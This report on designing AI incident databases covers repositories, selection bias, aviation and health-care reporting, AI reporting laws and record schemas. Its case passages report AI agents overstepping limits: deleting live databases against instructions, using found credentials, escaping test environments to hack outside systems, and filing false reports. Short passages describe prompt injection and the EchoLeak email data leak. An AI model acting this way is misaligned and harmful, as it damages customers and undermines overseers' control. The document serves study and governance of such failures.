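# Building AI incident databases that can trace failures to their causes

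## What AI incident databases hold and what tracing a cause requires

An AI incident database collects records of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Researchers, non-profit groups and intergovernmental bodies run the best-known ones and fill them largely from news coverage of events such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance or a lawyer filing citations that a chatbot invented. The databases are meant to help developers and regulators learn from a failure before someone else repeats it. To do that, developers and regulators need to know why the system failed, which news stories often don't explain.

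### Reports, incidents and near misses

A report is a source document describing an event, such as a news article, a court filing or a company's disclosure. An incident is one bounded event in which an AI system contributed to harm or near harm, and several reports may describe it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the AI Incident Database (AIID), covers 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, or about five reports per incident. The AIID's editors treat reports as evidence and write each incident record as a short account of what that evidence supports. They record allegations and do not rule on every factual claim, according to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026).

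A near miss is an event that could readily have caused harm but did not. For example, a software agent might start deleting a customer's files, and an engineer might notice and cut its connection in time. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, this counts because something outside the system prevented the harm. If the agent's own safeguard had stopped the deletion, the editors would usually leave the event out because the system had contained the problem as designed. This rule makes sense for a record of harm, but it excludes cases that are useful for studying the model, since the agent attempted the same deletion either way.

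A hazard is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, even if no event has yet come close to causing it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines the term broadly enough to include both near misses and plain warnings. On 1 December 2026 its public monitor, *AIM*, listed as a hazard a former OpenAI researcher's forecast that advanced AI could collapse asset prices. The AIID files hazards separately, as "issues", and reporting laws use different boundaries again, mostly starting from realised harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared these definitions and found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely.

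A model property is a feature of a model that someone could change: its training data, its training method, a capability, or a tendency such as retrying after an error. The system configuration is the model version together with its instructions, tools, permissions and surrounding software at the time of the incident. If an agent keeps going after an error message and wipes a database, that behavior may reflect a model property, while the password that gave it access is part of the configuration.

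### The main repositories

The AIID accepts links from the public, and its editors group them into incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) gives the latest record number as 1618 at the end of July 2026. This differs slightly from the number of incidents, because editors sometimes merge duplicates and retire one of the record numbers.

The OECD's monitor is much larger than the AIID, with about 19,533 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. Language models sort events from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, and write the summaries, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Automation and the inclusion of hazards probably account for much of the difference in size. The OECD accepts that its entries likely cover only a subset of the incidents and hazards that occur.

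The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository is an independent, manually curated collection. It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*. Its current size is uncertain. An undated beSpacific post, *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, puts it at more than 1,000 entries, but that figure is probably out of date.

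The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the AIID's records under five schemes, and gathers no events of its own. One of the schemes is called "causal". According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), it covers the stage of the AI lifecycle from which the harm stems and whether the harm was intentional. These facts are useful for sorting records, but "unintentional, after deployment" fits almost any accident with a coding agent, whatever went wrong inside the agent.

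The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) is narrower, covering only AI agents, meaning systems that act through tools and delegated authority. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) report 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 through 2026. The sources include security advisories and researchers' demonstrations as well as press accounts, so many of the records describe what an agent could do rather than harm a customer suffered. The team works for a company that sells agent-security products and discloses this conflict of interest.

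### Three questions about one deletion

In a hypothetical case, a company lets a coding agent clear out old storage for a customer, who has told it to leave live data alone. Partway through, the agent hits an error, retries with a broader command and deletes the customer's live database. Kumar and colleagues record a similar incident from July 2025, in which a coding agent on Replit, a software development platform, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

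Someone who asks why the agent did this could be asking any of these questions:

1. What caused this deletion?
2. Does a model property, say the tendency to press on after errors, raise the rate of such deletions?
3. Would changing that property lower the rate?

Asking what caused this deletion means asking a counterfactual question: what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same? The agent could not have deleted the database with read-only credentials. The data would also have survived if the agent had stopped at the error. Both statements can be true, so an incident often has no single cause. It is better to identify contributing factors, meaning conditions without which the incident would have been less likely or less harmful.

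Tracing a failure to its cause starts with a record of the agent's commands in order, the instructions the model actually received, its permissions and the exact model version. Sidhu and colleagues would also include organisational records, such as which safeguards the company had documented and who had to approve what. An investigator can use these records to establish the sequence of events, but can't tell from them alone what would have happened if one thing had been different. To test that, the investigator would ideally restore the situation, change that one thing and run it many times, since a model can respond differently to the same input.

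When the AIID's editors decide whether to admit an incident, they ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system. This counterfactual test is sensible for admission, but it doesn't show whether a particular property of the agent caused the harm. For that, a developer needs to know what would have happened if the same agent had done the same job with that one property changed.

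To find out whether pressing on after errors raises the *rate* of deletions, researchers need to know how many tasks, including successful ones, were carried out by models with and without this tendency. They also need the number of deletions in each group and enough detail about the circumstances to compare similar tasks. An incident database can't provide all of this because it records only failures. Finding the cause of one deletion doesn't establish the effect on the rate either. The agent's persistence may well have contributed to this deletion, but over a million tasks the same persistence could mean that fewer customers lose data, because the agent finishes backups that a less persistent one would abandon.

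Even if persistence does raise the rate of deletions, training it away might not help. Developers can rarely change one tendency without changing others, and customers adapt to the new behavior. An agent that stops at every error may ask for approval so often that people approve without reading, or give it wider permissions to avoid the requests. The most convincing evidence would come from a trial in which the developer randomly assigns tasks to the old model and the altered one, so that neither the customer nor the type of task determines which model is used. The developer would count deletions under both models for long enough for customers to settle into new habits.

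### Why more records do not settle it

An anecdote here is a record that lacks the information needed to distinguish between rival explanations, even if it is long, detailed and true. For example, a news story might report that an agent deleted a database after its user had told it not to. The model may have disregarded the instruction, or the surrounding software may have dropped it from the text passed to the model. The story would read the same either way, but the first explanation calls for retraining and the second for a software fix.

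In AIR, Kumar and colleagues list the agent's level of tool access as unknown in all 487 records, and for 390 of them the sources do not describe how any controls performed. More reports on the same event do not necessarily settle its cause. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021), which introduced the AIID, gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The database then held 18 reports on the crashes, but people still disagreed about how far technology or human factors were to blame.

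Anecdotes may not average out, even in large numbers. In an invented example, model A tends to press on after errors and model B tends to stop, but this difference has no effect on deletions. A database could still contain 34 deletions by model A and 4 by model B.

Part of the gap comes from selection bias, the distortion that arises when some events are more likely than others to enter a database. Model A is famous, so journalists cover half of its deletions but only a quarter of model B's. The true numbers of deletions are 68 for model A and 16 for model B. The AIID contains a real example of uneven collection. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo and searched back through the local press for more. The resulting cluster of Kosovan incidents partly reflects his search.

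Another part is exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred. Model A carried out 200,000 tasks and model B 100,000, so their rates were 3.4 and 1.6 deletions per 10,000 tasks. Aviation has long had exposure figures. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) lists aircraft departures, passenger departures and flight hours as the usual measures. Public AI figures generally lack such measures. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reported from AIID data that reports of AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The OECD notes that incidents in its monitor have fallen as a share of all AI news, but neither figure is a rate per use.

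The remaining problem is confounding, a misleading association between two things produced by a third that influences both. Customers who want work done unattended tend to choose model A, and they also tend to give their agent access to live data, where mistakes do more harm. Model A did 160,000 of its 200,000 tasks with live access, while model B did 20,000 of its 100,000. The rest ran on test copies, from which mistakes reach live data less often. Comparing the models separately on each kind of task shows no difference between them.

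| | Model A | Model B | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions in the database | 34 | 4 | 8.5 times |
| Deletions that happened | 68 | 16 | 4.25 times |
| Per 10,000 tasks | 3.4 | 1.6 | about 2.1 times |
| Per 10,000 tasks with live access | 4 | 4 | equal |
| Per 10,000 tasks on test copies | 1 | 1 | equal |

Here all the errors shift the result in the same direction. They could as easily shift it in opposite directions and hide a property that causes deletions. More records of the same kind would make the 8.5 more precise but not more accurate.

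### The aviation analogy

McGregor founded the AIID on an analogy with commercial aviation. He argued that companies kept making the same mistakes with AI because the field had no collective memory of its failures, whereas much of the improvement in air safety came from a shared archive of accidents and incidents. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them. McGregor cited an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. He credited self-examination as well as decades of improvement in safety systems and training, so the figure doesn't isolate the archive's contribution.

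The aviation archive that inspired the AI Incident Database (AIID) indexes flight log data and the findings of expert investigators, who examine both the machine and the people. The AIID adopted the idea of a shared, searchable record, but filled it with documents from the popular, trade and academic press. Its editors later began tagging official responses from developers and deployers, hoping to supply the missing detail, but *From Incidents to Insights* reports that very few have appeared.

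Aviation has a large archive of uninvestigated accounts, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds and NASA runs. It might seem the more realistic template for AI. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Connell, 2017) begins the system's history with a fatal TWA crash into a mountain in 1974. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. Since 1976, pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report such events confidentially, and those who file within ten days gain limited immunity from enforcement.

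This is very good for discovering that a danger exists but poor for finding out how common it is, as the agencies behind it acknowledge. The FAA warns that people differ in their awareness of the system and their motives for reporting, and generally advises against using the reports to determine distributions or trends. Kumar and colleagues cite a similar 1996 statement by NASA that the reports cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of events. Less than a fifth of submitted reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

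The accounts are also weak evidence of cause. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* carries a notice that the agency does not verify or validate reports. The FAA gives the example of clear-air turbulence, where even senior pilots' estimates of how far the aircraft dropped often differ considerably from the flight data recorder. Aviation can tolerate this because it has the recorders, and because ASRS staff pass any report of an accident to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates. An AI database built on the ASRS model alone would have neither recorders nor investigators, and one built on press accounts often lacks even a first-hand account. Records can also easily lose the detail that matters most for comparison. Until 1995, ASRS staff removed the aircraft's make and model from every entry.

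## How events reach a database and which ones never do

Suppose the coding agent has deleted the customer's live database. The deletion will appear in a public repository only if someone notices it, connects it to the agent and tells an outsider, and an editor then accepts the account. Events drop out at each step, and the missing events differ from the ones that are recorded.

### From occurrence to record

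A customer would notice a missing database quickly, but other failures are harder to see. Developers run automated classifiers on their models' inputs and outputs, and slower checks on stored logs, but these miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Developers may completely miss harm that is spread thinly over many people. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers also can't easily observe incidents with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

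Companies can also detect incidents late. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had little left to investigate by then.

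Once a company knows about an incident, it still has to decide whom to tell. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two cases. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Both cases became public because the victims or the methods were newsworthy. A small firm that loses its database to an agent and accepts a refund is not newsworthy in that way, and it may have little reason to publicise its own mistake in giving the agent access.

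The last step is acceptance. Editors at the AIID need to know what happened, to whom and in what setting, and they need a source that supports the claim that an AI system played a part. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually a product error or an "issue", not an incident.

### Safeguards that worked

At this step, the AIID's near-miss rule usually excludes events that a system's own safeguard stopped, which is a large class. The rule keeps the database manageable, because safety filters block outputs constantly and recording every block would make accidents hard to find.

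A database that records only failures can't show how well safeguards work. In a hypothetical example, approval prompts stop 980 of 1,000 attempted deletions, while an automatic block stops 30 of 50. The database would contain 20 failures of each, so the two safeguards would look equally bad, although the prompts stopped 98% of attempts and the block only 60%.

Customers who run the same model without a safeguard also get no warning, because the database omits the attempts that other customers' safeguards stopped.

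European aviation rules require airline crews to report when the collision-avoidance system orders them to climb or descend, even though the system is then working as designed. For AI, counts of attempted and blocked actions for each model version, with a full account of the unusual ones, would supply most of the missing information without requiring developers to write up every blocked action.

### What each channel brings in

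Press monitoring has the widest reach. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor, screened out hazards and merged duplicates. Of the 9,001 incidents left, 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor and 2,872 from the two hand-curated collections. Some of the 6,129 may be duplicates that the matching missed, but the curators clearly leave out a great deal that the press has covered. Journalists also report events that a company would rather keep quiet, though they rarely have the company's logs.

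Public submissions can add local or minor events that news monitoring misses, provided that someone affected knows the database exists. The AIID requires a source document with each submission, so a complaint without a published account is unlikely to be accepted. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend combining reports from the public with voluntary and mandatory reports from companies.

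Mandatory reports could supply the technical detail that news stories lack, but they may never reach public databases. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, not to the public. Information shared in confidence may never reach public databases either. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs a confidential channel for companies to report attacks on AI systems, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share vulnerabilities and threats, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how they use the agreement were unclear.

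Developers' public disclosures contain the best evidence on causes, because only the developer can see the model's full activity. Some developers now publish them regularly. In September 2026, OpenAI released a framework for reporting misalignment, along with reports of six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). However, the developer chooses which events to publish and how far back to look.

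Securities filings offer a partial check on what companies disclose when disclosure is required. US-listed companies must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face liability for misleading statements. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) found that 307 of the 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 involved a US-listed domestic company. These incidents involved 21 companies, with Alphabet and Meta accounting for more than half. For each incident, the researchers searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

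Only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%, were identifiable in the filings. For three more, the company mentioned a related lawsuit or regulatory action without describing the incident specifically. For 278, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and for 22 they contained nothing relevant. Chincholikar and Chawla then read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosure that the search had missed. One borderline case could raise the count from four to five.

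The few incidents that companies did disclose tended to involve large sums or formal proceedings. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from its robotaxi unit Cruise. Most of the incidents may not have been material to investors, so the other companies did not necessarily break the law by leaving them out. The study also excluded private companies, earnings calls, company blogs and unfiled press releases, so it does not measure all corporate disclosure.

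Allmendinger and colleagues checked only whether companies had disclosed the *type* of risk that an incident belonged to. Of 1,901 incidents with filings from before and after, half belonged to a type that the company had disclosed in neither period. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem. An incident database that relied on these filings would therefore over-represent failures that cost the company money.

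### The medical debate over volume and depth

From 2003, England's health service tried to collect reports of nearly every patient safety incident from hospitals and other providers through its National Reporting and Learning System. The system came to receive about two million reports a year, most of which described little or no harm.

Kaveh Shojania argued in *The Frustrating Case of Incident-Reporting Systems* (2008) that hospitals had put great effort into gathering reports and had too little to show for it. Carl Macrae developed the criticism in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016), arguing that health care had copied aviation's reporting but not the capacity to investigate that made the reports useful. Staff filed large numbers of reports about familiar problems, managers treated the totals as a measure of safety, and the people who might have investigated spent their time processing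 forms.

There is still a good case for collecting reports broadly. If a faulty pump kills one patient in each of four hospitals, each hospital may blame a nurse. Someone who sees all four reports is much more likely to suspect the pump. Severity is also a poor guide to how much people can learn from an event, because the same mistake may kill one patient and leave the next unharmed. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues also report the argument that some harms look trivial one at a time but become serious in aggregate. A regulator that accepted only severe cases would miss these harms.

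England has since separated collecting reports from investigating them. The Learn from Patient Safety Events service, which replaced the old national system, still collects reports widely, including examples of good care as well as incidents and risks. The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, published in 2022, governs how organisations respond. Previously, hospitals had to investigate any incident that met a definition of "serious", often using a form of root cause analysis that had critics. Now each organisation plans which events to study in depth based on what it expects to learn, and reviews others more quickly. Some events, including deaths that problems in care probably caused, still require a full investigation. It isn't yet clear whether the new approach prevents more harm.

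The debate suggests that a larger intake is worthwhile for AI databases if someone can select a few cases and obtain the evidence on them. Editors at the AIID and the OECD can select cases, but they have no power to demand a company's logs.

### How aviation protects people who report

EU Regulation 376/2014 requires both mandatory and voluntary reporting channels in civil aviation. Pilots, engineers, controllers and certain others must report listed types of event that may pose a significant risk, normally within 72 hours. Anyone can use the voluntary channel to report other events or dangers. The employer must analyse the reports it receives. If it finds a safety risk, it must send the regulator preliminary results within 30 days and, generally, final results within three months.

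The regulation also protects people who report events. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of a report. Subject to their criminal law, states must not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they learned of only because someone reported them. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional duty. Aviation regulators call this a "just culture", in which people are expected to admit honest mistakes but are not excused for recklessness.

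Accident investigation has a separate safeguard in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the standard set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Investigators work solely to prevent future accidents, and any proceedings to assign blame or liability must be kept separate. The annex also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit voice recordings for other purposes. Courts can still hold an airline liable, but witnesses can talk to investigators with less fear that their statements will be used in the case.

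Who receives the reports matters too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as a separate design question. The US system described earlier sends pilots' reports to NASA, which cannot suspend their licences.

### What AI companies have to report

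AI law has mandatory channels, but their thresholds mostly require severe harm.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
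| EU AI Act, Article 55, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" at frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |

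California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident: death or injury caused by someone accessing or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Only the deception clause covers events that have not yet harmed anyone, and it excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it.

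The European Commission has drafted reporting templates in which a company first states what went wrong and the likely cause, then gives the definitive root cause in a final report. This suits investigations that take months, but authorities will learn little about causes if companies treat the first answer as sufficient and nobody follows up.

Reporting thresholds can leave out incidents that are worth studying because of how the AI behaved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said this did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The clauses on theft and loss of control did not apply because nobody had died or been injured. An outside group could investigate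 the incident only because OpenAI agreed.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report, because the Commission's view that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches isn't binding. This uncertainty may have kept another event from the authorities. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a distributor of software packages, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

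New York's law is also limited because it covers models based on the money and computing power spent on training them. Matias and Zhang argue that this misses the risk from agents, which depends more on their autonomy, tools and where people use them. The coding agent that deleted the customer's database might run on a model too small for the law to cover.

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report an AI system's break-ins. But in October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report and remedy rogue behavior immediately, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). It did so because Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website. The task force assigned an official to build a reporting system, but its first formal meeting discussed no new laws or rules,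 according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December the task force and companies agreed on deadlines under a nonbinding accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026).

Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on 16 October that is more useful for finding causes. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the developer is affected. The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify. As Hoefer explains, the agencies also create channels for reporting near misses and ask developers to preserve evidence and keep tamper-resistant logs. A company that ignores the guidance faces no stated penalty.

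GovAI recommends making much of this mandatory. Its brief would extend reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, where many of the 2026 break-ins began. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and independent investigators would examine the most serious events. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is behind it, so that victims can find out whose agent it was. After an incident, developers would have to plan repairs, regulators would check that they had made them, and other developers would learn the lessons. The brief also proposes a pilot of safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.

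### Legal discovery and safe harbours

The case for safe harbours starts from legal discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that discovery deters companies from writing down why their systems failed. A victim who sues has to establish harm, and a detailed, honest account of the failure could help them do so. Companies therefore collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". McGregor advises them to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That might well improve the company's product, but competitors and researchers would never see the explanation of why the system failed.

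Whether a safe harbour would help depends on what it protects against. A regulator can promise not to penalise a company that reports, much as US pilots gain limited immunity from enforcement. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the Super Intelligence Force urged agencies in mid-November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months. This is weak evidence, since Emergent is a software company citing an unnamed official, and its article is inconsistent about the day of the meeting. Even if the account is right, the customer who lost a database could still sue and demand the company's report, so a promise from regulators would not address McGregor's main worry.

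Immunity from lawsuits would remove that worry, but the customer would bear the loss from a failure, and the developer would have less reason to prevent the next one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes such immunity as a "carrot" that a government could offer in exchange for audits and transparency. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that the law should instead hold AI companies liable for more of what their systems do.

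A narrower option is to keep the causal analysis out of court but leave the underlying facts available. US law does something similar for air crashes. Parties to a damages suit can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions on probable cause, but they can use its factual findings. In the deletion case, the customer could obtain the agent's commands and permissions but not the engineers' explanation of why it continued. This option answers McGregor's argument most directly, but it would still make some claims harder to win, because outsiders may struggle to interpret the logs without that explanation.

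Companies may still misreport incidents when they have legal protection. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* pairs safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggests that approved auditors could help detect it. Safe harbours wouldn't produce reports of incidents that a company hasn't noticed, and might not persuade a company that fears bad publicity more than lawsuits. Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of their agents' break-ins without waiting for a safe harbour, so legal risk evidently doesn't always stop companies from disclosing incidents.

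Regulation 376/2014 protects a pilot from the airline as well as from the state. If an AI safe harbour covers only the company, an engineer who finds an embarrassing failure may still fear for her job, and the company may never learn that it has something to report.

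## What a record must contain

Even a company that reports an incident candidly may leave out what an investigator needs if the form has no field for it. Public repositories usually keep one main entry per incident, with a title, a date, a short description and some labels. That is enough to find the incident again, but tracing its cause requires several linked tables, in which each row has an identifier that rows in other tables can reference.

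### Seven linked tables

A real deletion from April 2026 shows what the tables have to hold. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts the incident as told by the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The coding agent Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a login failed. To get past the failure, it searched the company's code and found an access token that someone had created for managing web domains. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held both the live database and its backups, which took nine seconds.

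| Table | What one row describes | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | One source document | Do ten articles confirm one another, or repeat one post? |
| Incidents | One bounded event | How many times did this happen? |
| System configurations | A model version with its instructions, tools, permissions and surrounding software | Do these failures share a model, or only a brand name? |
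| Events | One step, with its time and who or what took it | Did the suspected cause come before the effect? |
| Contributing factors | One condition that made a particular step more likely or more harmful | Which change would have broken the chain? |
| Evidence | One claim and the passage or log entry behind it | How does anyone know this? |
| Corrective actions | One change, its date and the factor it addresses | Did the fix work? |

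Reports and incidents need separate tables because an incident can appear in several articles and an article can cover several incidents. Atherton and McGregor allow the same report to support two AIID records, one for a whole deception campaign and one for a notable attack within it. Each report's row should also record where its author got the facts, because if ten articles about PocketOS all rely on the founder's post, they provide only one independent account.

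Configurations get their own table because the same configuration can appear in many incidents, and one incident can involve several agents. Each row should describe the system as it was at the time of the incident. Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name, so the name "Cursor" alone would not be enough to compare two incidents a year apart.

The configuration should also list the agent's instructions separately from its permissions. The PocketOS agent reportedly had instructions not to touch live systems, but its access token let it delete them. If the record contained only the instructions, an analyst might suspect a break-in.

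The events table preserves order, which can rule out explanations. If the PocketOS agent had found the token before the login failed, the failed login could not have prompted the search. Order also helps distinguish incidents that look alike. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) repeats an example of two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar injuries. Unexpected braking triggered one crash, and a misidentified stop sign triggered the other. A record of only the vehicle, the collision and the injuries would make them look like the same failure.

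A record should link each contributing factor to a particular event rather than to the incident as a whole. At PocketOS, the token's broad permissions contributed to the deletion. Keeping the backups on the same volume made the loss worse but did not contribute to the deletion itself. If the record listed both in a single "causes" field, someone counting causes across many records could wrongly count backup placement as a reason agents delete databases.

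The evidence table links each claim to its source, so an editor can record conflicting claims about one field without choosing between them. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to pause or revise a record if later reporting undermines its core premise, for example by exposing a forged forensic report. The table would also help the editor find every field that relied on the forgery.

A record should link each corrective action to the factor it addresses and to the new configuration it creates. Suppose a hosting company moves its customers' backups to separate storage on 1 June. Only incidents under the new arrangement can show whether the change helps customers recover their data, and even if it does, agents might still delete databases as often as before.

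### What the AIID and AIR hold

The AIID already has part of this structure. Besides reports, incidents and issues, it has variants, entities and responses. A variant is a separate incident that involves the same system as a recorded incident and has substantially similar causes and harms. All three conditions normally have to hold, so if the system is unknown, editors usually mark the two incidents as "related" instead. Atherton and McGregor say that this weaker link does not prove a shared cause.

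Entities are the people, organisations, products and groups that appear in incidents. Editors choose them from one shared list and place each in a field that gives its role: developer, deployer, harmed or nearly harmed party, or implicated system. Editors also pair a specific name with a general class, such as Waymo with developers of automated driving systems, which makes similar incidents easy to retrieve. The site shows which entities appear in the same incidents, which is useful for browsing, but two companies can share an incident without any other connection.

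Responses cover containment, correction, investigation, accountability, redress and changes in governance. Editors can add one later without altering the boundary of the incident.

The AIID has much less room for the sequence of events. Each incident has one main date and a description of about 500 characters, and notes on chronology are optional. Causes appear only in optional classification schemes, none of which covers the whole database, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

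AIR has less general coverage but requires more detail on how an agent was involved. Kumar and colleagues code these points separately for every record:

- **Causal role.** The agent acted (380 records), the AI was the target (69), a person acted on its output (36), or the source only drew a response out of it (2).
- **Disclosure route.** The event came to light as an attack or attempted attack in the wild, a safety failure with no attacker, a vulnerability that someone disclosed responsibly, or a research demonstration.
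- **Realised or demonstrated harm.** Harm counts as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence.
- **Autonomy.** Coders choose the highest level of independent action in the event itself, from assistant to fully autonomous, and ignore the product's marketing.
- **Trigger.** There are eight families, including indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

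EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows most clearly why these fields should be separate. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Copilot leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything in it. Kumar and colleagues code the harm as demonstrated because nobody documented a harmed customer. Of the 285 records that came from responsible disclosure or research demonstrations, only five involve realised harm, compared with 179 of the other 202 records. A database that labelled them all "incidents" would mix realised harm with potential harm.

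AIR still lacks some of what a causal comparison requires. Kumar and colleagues describe system fields for the type of system, its autonomy, capabilities, target and vendor, but not for the model version. They also require a verbatim quotation for every record, which is a good safeguard against invented incidents, but they point out that a quotation shows only that a source made a claim.

### Three proposed templates

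The OECD has tried to agree on a common set of fields that many countries could use. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) propose 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They started with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AIID, the OECD's own incident monitor, its portal on product recalls and its scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept those that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added others that supplied essential details.

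This is a sensible way to find fields that countries can agree on, but it favours what existing databases already collect. If most of them lack permissions or command logs, those fields will rarely be selected. Perset and colleagues accept that regulators may need further guidelines to get information on causes from companies with privileged access. Sidhu and colleagues note that the framework does let a reporter choose between a direct cause and a contributing factor, and describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system.

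The European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is better at identifying the product. It has fields for the model, serial number, lot number, software version and firmware version. It also refers to the "manufacturer", so the drafters may have adapted it from a form for physical products. The software version is valuable, but an agent's behavior can change greatly within the same version if its instructions or tools change, and the form has no fields for either.

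Companies describe causes in free text at every stage of the Commission's form. The form has separate boxes for the dates of the incident and its detection, but none for the steps in between. A company could include those steps in the description, but it could also complete the form with a two-sentence description that leaves them out.

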